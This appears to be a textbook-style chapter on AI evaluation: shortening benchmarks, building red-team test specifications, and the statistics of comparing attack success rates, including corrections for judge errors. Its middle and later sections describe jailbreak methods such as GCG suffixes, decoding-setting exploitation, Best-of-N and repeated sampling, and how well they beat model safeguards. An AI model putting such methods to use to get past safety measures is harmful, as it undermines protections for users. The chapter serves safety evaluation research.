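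Stopping a benchmark early can also make ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. An evaluator who checks a 95% interval after every answer has many chances to stop on a lucky streak, so the interval will miss the true score more than 5% of the time. Some methods use wider intervals that remain valid under repeated checking. These methods save a lot of work when one model is clearly better, but they may need almost the full benchmark when two models are closely matched.

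A single ability score $\theta$ also hides differences between skills. Two models with the same $\theta$ have the same predicted score on every item, even if one fails every item in a category. Fluid, an adaptive system from 2025, has this limitation because it places all models on one ability scale.

### What different methods need

Early studies found that less than 20% of the questions in benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K could give results close to the full score. In 2024, tinyBenchmarks used an item response model with several abilities, grouped questions that behaved alike, and kept representatives of each group. Ling and colleagues, who divide the methods for selecting questions into six families, now conclude that no single fraction is safe for every benchmark.

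| Family | Data it needs | How it saves work | When it fails | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based | The questions, or only a random sampling rule | Picks a varied subset | Differently worded questions test the same skill, or the sample is too small | Sample more from each topic, or run everything |
| Historical-response | Earlier models' answers to individual questions | Picks questions that predicted earlier scores | The new model behaves differently, or the earlier models were too few or too alike | Collect new answers, or sample at random |
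| Target-conditioned | A cheap signal from the new model, such as a short trial run | Picks a batch suited to that model | The signal misleads, or costs nearly as much as the test | Add random questions with trusted scoring |
| Cross-benchmark | Earlier models' results across a suite | Skips questions, whole benchmarks or expensive tasks | Relations between benchmarks change | Run the affected benchmarks directly |
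| Adaptive item selection | The new model's answers as they arrive, and usually earlier models' answers | Picks the most informative next question | The chosen questions no longer represent the benchmark | Use a fixed set, or run everything |
| Sequential stopping | Results as they arrive, and a valid stopping rule | Stops once the answer is clear | The models are nearly tied | Keep testing, or report no clear winner |

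An evaluator can use earlier models' answers to design a smaller test, but unless public results exist, collecting those answers takes many full evaluations. If collecting them costs as much as 50 full evaluations and the smaller test costs 5% of a full one, the evaluator breaks even only at the 53rd new model. Updating the collected answers raises that number.

Ling and colleagues cite work by Jiang and others, who found that estimates of how hard a question is, and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones, can become unstable when there are few earlier models or when those models have similar abilities. This can distort a short test's rankings. According to Smola, a 2025 comparison by Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found that choosing questions at random and using a regression did better than most methods that select questions by model confidence or item response theory. Those methods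 performed worse when new models were stronger than the earlier ones.

Some benchmarks are instead shortened to remove flawed questions, such as those with wrong answer keys or those a model can guess from the wording of the options. Removing these questions should change the score. Ling and colleagues call this benchmark repair, and say that the repaired version needs validating as a new test.

### Do new models fail in the same pattern as old ones?

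All methods that learn from earlier models assume that the relations among past scores will hold for the next model. Randomly splitting existing models tests this assumption only weakly, because close relatives of a held-out model are often among the models used for selection. Smola therefore also held out whole families of models, such as all those from one developer. On MTEB, $R^2$ fell from 0.77 with a random split to 0.62 with whole families held out. It was 0.87 for one family and 0.32 for another, even though the procedure chose nearly the same benchmarks each time. On HELM Lite, a general suite, $R^2$ fell from 0.72 to 0.38, while on MMLU it hardly changed.

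He also used 30 models from the first release of HELM Lite to choose five benchmarks, then predicted the scores of 61 models from later releases. Facility location reached an $R^2$ of 0.72, against 0.38 for random selection. This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because part of it comes from a general rise in scores. If old models average 50% on a test and new ones average 80%, a method that predicts 80% for every new model will be much more accurate than predicting the old average, even though it doesn't distinguish between the new models.

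The HELM Lite result fell to 0.37 when measured against the new models' own average, about 0.31 lower than in random splits of the same models. The drop was larger in Epoch AI's collection of benchmark results, where the new models scored far above the old ones. When models released before January 2025 were used to predict later ones, facility location's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to −0.96, and every other method Smola tried also scored zero or below. Knowing only the new models' average would have given better predictions. Each test used a single cut-off date, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the results are good reason to distrust a selection checked only on random splits.

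Gaps in the published scores make the problem worse. The usual methods for estimating correlations from an incomplete table assume that scores are missing at random. Smola considers that unlikely, because a model's age, popularity and developer all affect which benchmarks people run on it. If developers publish mainly their better results, for example, the correlations will describe those results rather than the models' full behaviour.

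Ling and colleagues recommend matching the check to how the short suite will be used. An evaluator who plans to test models from new developers should hold out whole model families, and one who plans to test next year's models should hold out the most recent ones. A stricter check is to fix the selection now, wait for new models, and run both the short and the full suite on them.

### Why good average predictions can miss a danger

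Even a selection that passes these checks may miss a rare danger, because average error gives such a danger little weight. Suppose five of a benchmark's 1,000 questions test for one dangerous behaviour, and a new model fails all five where earlier models passed. Those failures lower its overall score by only half a percentage point. A short test that estimates the overall score to within one point would count as accurate even if it included none of the five.

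If every earlier model passed a safety test, the test's scores don't vary, so its correlation with any other benchmark is undefined and no analysis of those scores can predict the first failure. Facility location also treats negative correlations as zero. If stronger models did worse on a safety test, a benchmark that predicted the decline would count for nothing. It would count in a version that squares the correlations, although the two versions performed almost identically on Smola's eleven tables.

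Scores on new kinds of test are also hard to predict from scores on old ones. Smola left out one group of related benchmarks at a time, chose five of the remaining benchmarks, and used them to predict scores on the missing group. On MTEB, the chosen benchmarks reached an $R^2$ of 0.67 and random ones reached 0.68. On MERGED, both reached 0.28. When he included the missing group's scores among the prediction targets during selection, but still chose no benchmarks from that group, the $R^2$ on MTEB rose to 0.71. An evaluator who adds a new kind of safety test should therefore include its scores among the prediction targets as soon as they are available for some models.

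The simplest protection is to make some tests compulsory. Smola suggests adding them to the set before greedy selection begins, so that the procedure fills only the remaining slots. In the three-benchmark example, the evaluator would run C first and then use any second slot for A. Giving C more weight also works, but someone has to choose the weight. With only one slot, C is selected only if its explained variance is weighted at least 1.81 times as heavily as that of A or B.

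Random extra questions protect against a different problem, which is that the predictions may be wrong across the board. Suppose a model of past results predicts that a new system will answer 92% of a benchmark correctly. The evaluator runs 400 randomly chosen questions, for which the average prediction is also 92%, and the system gets 85% right. Adding the average error to the original prediction gives a corrected score of 85%. In general,

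$$\hat s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat y_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}}(y_i - \hat y_i)$$

where $\hat y$ is a predicted result, $y$ an actual one, $N$ the number of questions in the benchmark and $n$ the number in the random sample. If the evaluator makes the predictions without looking at the sampled answers, the estimate is right on average even when the predictions are bad, though bad predictions make it less precise. A random sample that developers can't foresee is also harder to train for.

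But a random sample of questions can easily miss a narrow failure. In the benchmark with five dangerous questions, a random sample of 50 has about a 77% chance of containing none of them. The evaluator should run all five on every model and report them separately, regardless of the predicted results. If the category matters enough to affect a release, five questions are probably too few, and the evaluator should spend some of the money saved elsewhere on writing more.

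## How should red-team prompts be chosen?

Red-team prompts are harder to choose than exam questions because there is no syllabus to draw them from, and testers can keep inventing new requests. The prompts in a test are a sample, and the failure rate means little unless readers know what they were sampled from. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing, describes a common practice in which testers try creative prompts, record the failures and write a report. It compares this to examining a student with whatever questions come to mind.

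### Writing a specification

The chapter's remedy is for the evaluator to write a red-team test specification before anyone writes a prompt. The specification sets out the categories of misbehaviour, the minimum number of items in each, the range of difficulty, and the criteria for judging a response a failure. Listing the attack goals as well makes it easier to see what the prompt set leaves out. Here is part of an invented specification for a bank's customer-service chatbot:

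| Category | Example of an attack goal | Minimum number of goals | Range of difficulty | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Learn another customer's balance | 40 | From one direct request to a long conversation | The reply contains any true detail of another person's account |
| Fraud | Get a message that impersonates the bank | 40 | The same | A recipient could mistake the message for a real one |
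| Unauthorized action | Have a fee refunded against the bank's rules | 60 | The same, plus instructions hidden in uploaded documents | The refund goes through, whatever the chatbot writes |

The failure criteria need the most care where law or custom varies. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 22 people who create or reuse red-team datasets. One of them, a researcher working abroad, struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country was different. Others couldn't say whether a model that supplied a pop star's lyrics had infringed copyright. If the specification doesn't cover such cases, judges will decide them differently.

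The range of difficulty in a set of red-team prompts determines which models it can distinguish. A set of weak attacks soon becomes saturated, while a set written entirely by experts may not separate the weaker models from each other. OpenAI introduced a harder set of requests for disallowed content, called Production Benchmarks, because its standard set was largely saturated by the time it released GPT-5. Evaluators can estimate the difficulty of red-team prompts from earlier models' results, as they do for exam questions.

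### Goals and wordings

Counting prompts can give a false impression of how much a set covers. Suppose a set has 500 prompts, made by wording 20 attack goals in 25 ways each. A model that refuses one wording of a request will often refuse the others, so the results are grouped, like those for DROP's questions about a shared passage. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction for families of similar prompts:

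$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $m$ the number in each family, and $\rho$ the correlation between results in the same family, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With $\rho = 0.1$, the 500 prompts give about as precise an estimate as 147 independent ones. If the evaluator instead wrote 100 goals in five wordings each, the 500 prompts would be equivalent to about 357 independent ones.

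Extra wordings still help show whether a safeguard depends on how someone phrases a request, but the evaluator has to keep track of which prompts share a goal. Suppose that for each of the 20 goals, exactly one of its 25 wordings works. The success rate is then 4% if the evaluator counts prompts and 100% if they count goals. The 4% rate describes an attacker who tries one wording at random, and the 100% rate describes one who tries all 25.

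### Public sets, human testers and automated generation

Fixed public sets are cheap and let evaluators give every model the same prompts, but their coverage is narrow. Kaur compared two of the most widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from users of a chatbot site. Prompts in the two sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, but they weren't designed to. They might still resemble what real attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

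Anyone who reuses a public dataset also adopts its creators' idea of harm. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 10 worked with existing datasets and 19 studied only single messages, although some harms appear only over a longer conversation. Most such datasets are also in English, which leaves gaps in other languages. One interviewee asked a model in two languages whether long phone use would damage their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A test in one language would have found only one of these problems. Most of the interviewees were academics and only three worked in industry, so the interviews show little about how companies build their private datasets.

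Human testers can discover failures that nobody thought to specify, particularly when their instructions are broad. But the evaluator won't know until afterwards which categories they covered or how difficult their prompts were. Testers paid for each success also have a reason to repeat whatever works. Giving testers assigned categories and a common scoring guide makes their results easier to interpret, but they will find fewer unexpected failures.

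A fixed budget also forces a choice between breadth and depth. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two 50-hour plans, one in which 50 testers each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks and one in which five experts each spend ten hours on a single category. The broad plan has better content validity. The expert plan examines at most five categories, but it produces harder prompts, which can distinguish between models that resist everything a beginner would try. A developer that doesn't know where its model is weak should start with the broad plan, then send experts to the categories where failures appeared or where even one failure would be serious.

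Automated systems can make the same choice continuously. *CART* (2026) describes a tester that scans every risk category once and then often returns to the weaker ones. It picks the next category by Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each category, draws a random value from each range, and tests the category with the highest value. A category with two failures in four tests has a wide range, so it will often be tested again, while one with no failures in 200 tests rarely will. As with any search for failures, the share of tests that end in failure doesn't estimate the model's overall failure rate.

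Automated generation also produces many unusable questions. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) used one model to analyze another's answers to an existing test, identify possible weaknesses and write new questions to exploit them. Depending on the subject, a judge model rejected between 40% and 70% of the proposed questions for being wrong, off the subject or too easy. A check for near-duplicates removed another 20% to 50%. Without that check, many questions could target the same weakness and make the tested model look worse than it is.

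### How instructions shape what testers find

Human and automated testers both work from written instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) looked at how these instructions differ in practice, then tested whether the differences matter. They collected 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways. Their length ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and the exercises lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Some instructions defined every category of harm, while others never explained what would count as harm.

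Instructions for human testers usually stated an objective and often listed things they must not do. Instructions for AI agents typically assigned a role, fixed the output format and described the harm in general terms. Two exercises could therefore test the same system for the same kind of harm using instructions that had almost nothing in common. Some published reports don't describe the instructions.

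The researchers took five instruction texts that Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute had used with human testers. A language model rewrote each text for three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The least detailed versions named only the kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle level added a subtype, such as loss of life, and the most detailed versions also gave one specific example. The same model wrote 100 attack prompts from each version, and an existing automated method refined them against each of five target models. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A judge model scored each response out of 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a successful attack.

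| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the harm | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The effect of detail depended on the type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detail steadily lowered the success rate for harm to autonomy, from 19.2% to 15.3%, and for physical harm, from 14.6% to 12.5%. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level and then rose to 22.7%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that detail narrows the attacker's search, which makes attacks less successful if the model is well defended against that particular harm. On the largest target model, attacks for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions named only the broad category,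 and about 5% when they were more specific.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the testers' instructions account for nearly as much variation in results as the choice of target model. A typical difference between kinds of harm multiplied the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. But the kind of harm is part of the testers' assigned goal, so this comparison is mostly evidence that the choice of attack goals matters. The evidence about wording is weaker. All the factors together, including the target model, explained only about 10% of the variation.

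The figures for examples and definitions are the least reliable, because those features came with the source texts. Comparing instructions with and without worked examples means comparing a few of the five texts, which differ in many other ways. The result for length is based on 45 versions, and the analysis doesn't account for other similarities among the 100 prompts from each version, so it probably overstates the certainty. Long instructions did best in the raw figures, but short ones did best after the researchers adjusted for other factors. The main patterns also appeared when an unnamed leading model was used first as the attacker and then as a target, so they are less likely to be a quirk of the original models. This check doesn't separate the effect of examples from the other differences between the texts. No people took part, so the size of the effect on human testers is unknown.

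Even so, the experiment is a good reason to publish the instructions with the results, or at least to describe them if the full text would help attackers. If the instructions never mention privacy, a report with no privacy failures is poor evidence that the model protects privacy. A developer comparing two versions of a model should use the same instructions for both. A developer searching for new failures has more to gain from trying several sets of instructions.

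### How many prompts each category should get

Suppose a severe category makes up 1% of real requests, but the developer gives it half of a 1,000-prompt set because they care about it a great deal. The model fails on 10% of the severe prompts and 1% of the rest. That is 50 failures plus 5, for a raw failure rate of 5.5%.

That figure depends on the developer's decision to use 500 severe prompts. To estimate the rate in real use, the developer multiplies each category's failure rate $\hat p_h$ by its share of real requests $W_h$ and adds the results:

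$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h = 0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 0.011$$

The reweighted rate is 1.1%, a fifth of the raw one. Each figure has its own use.

| Figure | How to get it | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Failures among severe prompts | How often the model fails when someone makes a severe request |
| 5.5% | Failures among all prompts | Performance on this set, for comparing models that take the same test |
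| 1.1% | Category rates weighted by real use | The share of all real requests that end in a failure |
| 0.1% | 1% of 10% | The share of all real requests that end in a severe failure |

If the developer had chosen prompts in proportion to real use, only 10 of the 1,000 would have been severe, and the developer would have had a 35% chance of seeing no severe failures. With 500 severe prompts, the estimate for that category is 10% plus or minus about 2.6 points. However, the overall rate becomes less precise, with its standard error rising from 0.33 to 0.44 percentage points.

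The best allocation depends on what the developer wants to estimate. To estimate the overall failure rate most precisely, the developer should give each category prompts in proportion to $W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$, which gives the severe category about 30 of the 1,000. If the developer wants to estimate total harm, and counts a severe failure as 100 times as bad as an ordinary one, the severe category should get about 750. Both calculations need rough estimates of the failure rates, perhaps from a small trial run.

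Reweighting corrects for the number of prompts in each category, but not for how testers chose prompts within a category. If they kept only the severe prompts that looked likely to work, the 10% is too high, and so is any figure calculated from it. OpenAI's Production Benchmarks have this limitation because the company built them around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Its system card for GPT-5.5 warns that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic". The card also lists a separate evaluation with prompts representative of how people use ChatGPT. A developer needs both kinds of test to learn how a model handles difficult conversations and how often it fails in typical use.

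The reweighted rate is also the wrong figure for judging how well a model withstands a determined attacker. Someone trying to misuse the model will go straight to the severe category, however rare it is in ordinary traffic. The developer should instead start from the 10% and ask how far it would rise with a more skilled or more patient attacker.

### Harmless prompts

A system that refuses every request will pass a test made up entirely of harmful ones. Evaluators can catch this by including harmless prompts and counting refusals of them as errors. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to a medical diagnostic test, which has to detect the disease and also clear healthy people.

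| System | Harmful goals achieved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0% | 100% |
| A | 4% | 3% |
| B | 4% | 30% |

On harmful prompts alone, the useless system comes first and A and B tie. The second column shows that A is much better than B at telling the two kinds of request apart.

The harmless prompts should match the harmful ones in subject and vocabulary. If the harmless prompts were about recipes and holiday plans, B might answer them all, because it refuses only what sounds sensitive. An evaluator could pair a request for help threatening a neighbour with one for help writing the same neighbour a firm complaint about noise. A system that reacts mainly to the mention of a dispute will refuse both.

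XSTest has 250 safe prompts for measuring unnecessary refusals. Kaur found that people cite it to support the same kind of claim as AdvBench, although a refusal is an error on XSTest's safe prompts and a success on AdvBench. Evaluators should therefore report refusal rates on safe and harmful prompts separately, because a single average could hide a loss in usefulness when refusals increase. They should also check the labels, because some published sets label harmless questions as harmful.

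### Prompts chosen to beat one model

Testers often keep only the prompts that made a model fail. Comparing models on those prompts is unfair to the model used for filtering. Suppose models A and B each fail on 100 of 1,000 prompts, including 40 that both fail. If the testers keep the 100 that A failed, A fails all of them and B fails only 40. Filtering against B would reverse the ranking. Keeping all 160 prompts that either model failed treats A and B equally, but still gives an advantage to a third model that wasn't used for filtering.

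*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports this problem in older tests of language understanding. The researchers used a model to filter out the easier examples, then ranked a range of models on the rest. When the filter used the pretrained model that a ranked model was built on, that ranked model's position never improved. Strong filters also narrowed the gaps between scores. On two of the tests, every model scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change the order.

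The choice of model matters less when failures carry over from one model to another. Brown and colleagues found that questions aimed at a strong model were generally hard for weaker ones too. In forecasting, however, questions aimed at OpenAI's o1-mini were unusually easy for much weaker models. All the models in that experiment are now old, so an evaluator would need to check whether the pattern holds for current ones.

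Filtering can also make progress look faster than it is. If a developer builds a set from its last model's mistakes, an equally flawed new model with somewhat different weaknesses will get a better score. The developer can avoid this by writing the prompts from the specification and finalizing them before any of the models answers them. If it has to filter out easy prompts, it should use a model that isn't being compared and doesn't share a base model with any that are.

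## When can attack success rates be compared?

The usual summary of a red-team test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that the test counts as achieved. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that published ASR comparisons often don't support conclusions about which system is safer, though most readers would conclude that a system with an ASR of 12% is safer than one with 31%. They compare this to a medical trial that reports three-year survival for one treatment and two-year survival for another. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

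They argue that a comparison is fair when the two rates estimate target quantities that are meaningful to compare and each rate is a valid measurement of its own target. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a stricter version for practical use, in which both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and the judge has the same error rates on both sides.

### What a rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues define the target quantity with a probabilistic threat model, which has three parts:

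- the success criteria, which settle whether a response to a given request is forbidden behaviour
- the goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test's goals represent
- the conditions of attack, such as what the attacker knows about the system and what resources the attacker has

For the bank's chatbot, the test specification already sets the success criteria. The goal distribution might be the requests that fraudsters send to banks, and the conditions might allow text messages only. If the attacker makes one attempt per goal, the true success rate is

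$$a = \Pr_{g \sim D}\,[\,s(\text{response to } g) = 1\,]$$

where $g$ is a goal drawn from the distribution $D$, and $s$ is 1 if the response meets the success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. A real test has only a list of goals in place of $D$ and a fallible judge in place of $s$. If the attacker makes several attempts, the evaluator also needs a rule for combining them into one verdict on each goal.

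### The best of 392 attempts against one

Changing that rule can change the ASR greatly. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study by Huang and others, which compared two attack methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. The study's own method, Generation Exploitation, varies the settings that control how the model picks words. The older method, GCG, adds an optimized string of characters to the request. The study reported an ASR of 0.89 for Generation Exploitation and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that the new method was more effective.

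Generation Exploitation made 392 attempts at each goal, generating eight responses under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response for the judge to assess. GCG ran 500 rounds of optimization on each goal, but the judge assessed only a single response to the final string. If an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt, 392 independent attempts give it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but we can't tell from these figures. For a closer match, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 rounds succeeds.

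They also reran part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests at every setting. The single-attempt ASR on the 13B model stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (a higher temperature makes a model's output more random). But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the output became more random. With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others that had almost no chance of succeeding gained a small one. When the same average chance is spread over more requests, a larger share of them succeed at least once.

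This makes plain repetition a strong attack. A study by Chu and others compared 17 attack methods, allowing about 50 attempts per goal, but tried the unaltered requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how safe current models are. But anyone who claims a new attack is effective should show that it beats the same number of plain repetitions.

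### Harmless requests counted as attacks

Some of those 160 requests weren't harmful. Chu and others had written ten for each of 16 categories of forbidden use. In some categories, including adult content, 80% to 94% of the unaltered requests were counted as successes at the first attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions. The companies' policies don't forbid answering either one under any reasonable reading.

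They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, without giving it enough detail to do it. One asked for help producing a large number of campaign posts, and Llama 3 replied with questions about the campaign and wrote no posts. Chu and others had reported that attacks on political activities succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. Because answering only one of the ten requests would clearly have broken the policy, that figure is very weak evidence that the models broke the ban.

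Mislabelled requests can also reverse a comparison. Suppose 40 of 160 requests labelled harmful are actually harmless. A model that answers only those 40 has an ASR of 25%, while a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. The first model looks less safe even though it handled every request correctly.

Comparing attack success rates across categories is risky even when every label is right, because one category may contain easier requests. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. The comparison makes sense if the requests in each category are sampled from what real users send, since the rates then measure how often the model fails in practice.

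### How judge errors distort a rate

Even with the right goals and matched attempts, the measured ASR depends on the judge. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Let $a$ be the true success rate. A fraction $a$ of attacks succeed, and the judge catches a share TPR of them. The remaining $1-a$ fail, and the judge miscounts a share FPR of those. The expected measured rate $m$ is therefore

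$$m = \text{TPR}\cdot a + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Suppose two systems, A and B, are equally safe, but the judge mislabels failed attacks as successes twice as often for B, perhaps because B refuses in an unusual style.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 2% | 2% |
| Judge's TPR | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 5% | 10% |
| Genuine successes counted | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Failed attacks counted as successes | 4.9% | 9.8% |
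| Measured ASR | 6.7% | 11.6% |

Most of the "successes" in both columns are failed attacks that the judge mislabeled, because failed attacks are so much more common than successful ones. The judge's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of this problem. The judge labels about 95% of attacks on system A correctly but still reports more than three times the true success rate.

Attack success rates may not be comparable even if the judge is equally accurate on both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on two systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 16% on the first system, and rates of 90% and 30% on the second.

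In published results, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. Under a rule-based judge, one attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a judge built on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. A judge's error rate can differ between attacks as well as between systems. Attacks that add nonsense text to a request may produce confused answers that contain nothing harmful, and some judges count these as successes.

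### The same responses under different judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters in Garak, a popular open-source program that sends attack prompts to a model and scores the responses. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, three times each, and collected about 23,000 responses. Most of Garak's built-in judges follow fixed rules, such as looking for certain words. The researchers scored the same responses again with a language model, Grok-4.1, so any difference in scores had to come from the judging.

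The two kinds of judge disagreed on about 1% of responses in one category and 97% in another. Disagreement exceeded 50% in six of the 25 categories and 5% in 22. A third model, GPT-5.2, then judged responses in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time and the built-in judges 72%, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. A majority vote among three language models did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone.

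Erez and colleagues estimate that the choice of judge could move a category's ASR by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This worst case assumes that every disagreement shifts the rate the same way. If two judges disagree on 20% of responses but each is stricter on half of those, their ASRs are the same.

The accuracy figures depend on the referee, which is a language model. It matched human labels on 93% of a sample of 200 responses, but the study's first author did all the labelling. Of its 14 errors, ten counted failed attacks as successes and four counted successful attacks as failures. Different automated judges can also make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of four safety judges against human labels, describes requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

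### Correcting for a judge's errors

If an evaluator knows the judge's error rates, the formula for the measured rate can be solved for the true one:

$$\hat a = \frac{m - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives $(0.067 - 0.05)/0.85$ for system A and $(0.116 - 0.10)/0.80$ for system B, both of which equal 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

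In practice, the evaluator has to estimate the error rates by having people label some of the responses. Those estimates add uncertainty of their own:

$$\text{Var}(\hat a) \approx \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-\hat a)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0} + \hat a^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of goals in the test, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of failed and successful attacks that people labelled. If system A faces 1,000 goals and people label 200 attacks of each kind, the corrected rate is 2% plus or minus about 3.9 points, so the evaluator can't tell whether the system has any failures. Most of the uncertainty comes from the FPR. Labelling 2,000 failed attacks instead of 200 would cut the margin to about 2.1 points, but labelling more successful attacks would make almost no difference. Lee and colleagues recommend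 labelling a small trial batch first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between failed and successful attacks.

The correction becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, the denominator is 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the evaluator wrongly estimated the FPR for system A at 8%, the corrected rate would be about −1.6%.

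Using one system's error rates to correct another's score can be worse than not correcting it. Applying system A's error rates to system B gives B a corrected attack success rate of 7.8%, compared with 2% for A. This widens the gap between the two equally safe systems from 4.9 percentage points to 5.8.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when using a language model to mark Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology exam questions. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. The judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval well below zero. The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (TPR minus FPR was only 0.09). Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence,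 but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

A method called PPI++ did better. It estimates each model's score from human labels on a sample of that model's own answers and uses the judge only to adjust the estimate, giving the judge little weight when its marks are unreliable. It correctly put Gemma ahead, though by about 15 points. The test used exam answers rather than attacks, but the same formulas apply to both.

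Fiedler advises evaluators to report the judge's error rates for each model, and to make weaker claims when TPR minus FPR is low or differs between models. Even when that difference is similar for both models, they may need separate corrections. In the example with measured rates of 46% and 60%, TPR minus FPR is 0.6 for both models, but using one model's error rates to correct the other's measured rate would still give the wrong result.

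### What happens as attempts increase

Repeated attempts magnify judge errors, because the judge has more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a system refuses every request and a judge has an FPR of 1%. If the judge's errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one of 50 responses for 39% of the goals. With an FPR of 5%, that rises to 92%. A judge good enough for single attempts may therefore be useless for a best-of-50 test. Such mistakes, along with the harmless requests in the set, may partly explain the 83% for plain repetition on Llama 2.

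*A Coin Flip for Safety* audited several attacks, including Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate (ASR) of the attacks tested before correction for responses wrongly flagged as harmful, and the lowest afterwards. The correction multiplied each ASR by the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. This is a rough method because a goal with several flagged responses is more likely to have at least one that is actually harmful. The paper proposes collecting several flagged responses for each goal, instead of the usual practice of stopping at the first.

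The audit also reports that the judges' accuracy was close to chance, but that figure may be unreliable. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, so the sample left out the plain refusals that are easiest for judges to classify. The counts and percentages reported for the labelled responses also don't match.

Even with a perfect judge, the ASR rises with the number of attempts in a way that depends on the mix of goals. For a goal with a chance $p$ of success per attempt, the probability $(1-p)^K$ that all $K$ attempts fail shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this pattern for individual prompts, using data from an earlier study that had attacked several leading models with 159 prompts from HarmBench. But for most of the models, the average over all prompts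 followed a much slower curve, called a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR after } K \text{ attempts}) \approx cK^{-b}$$

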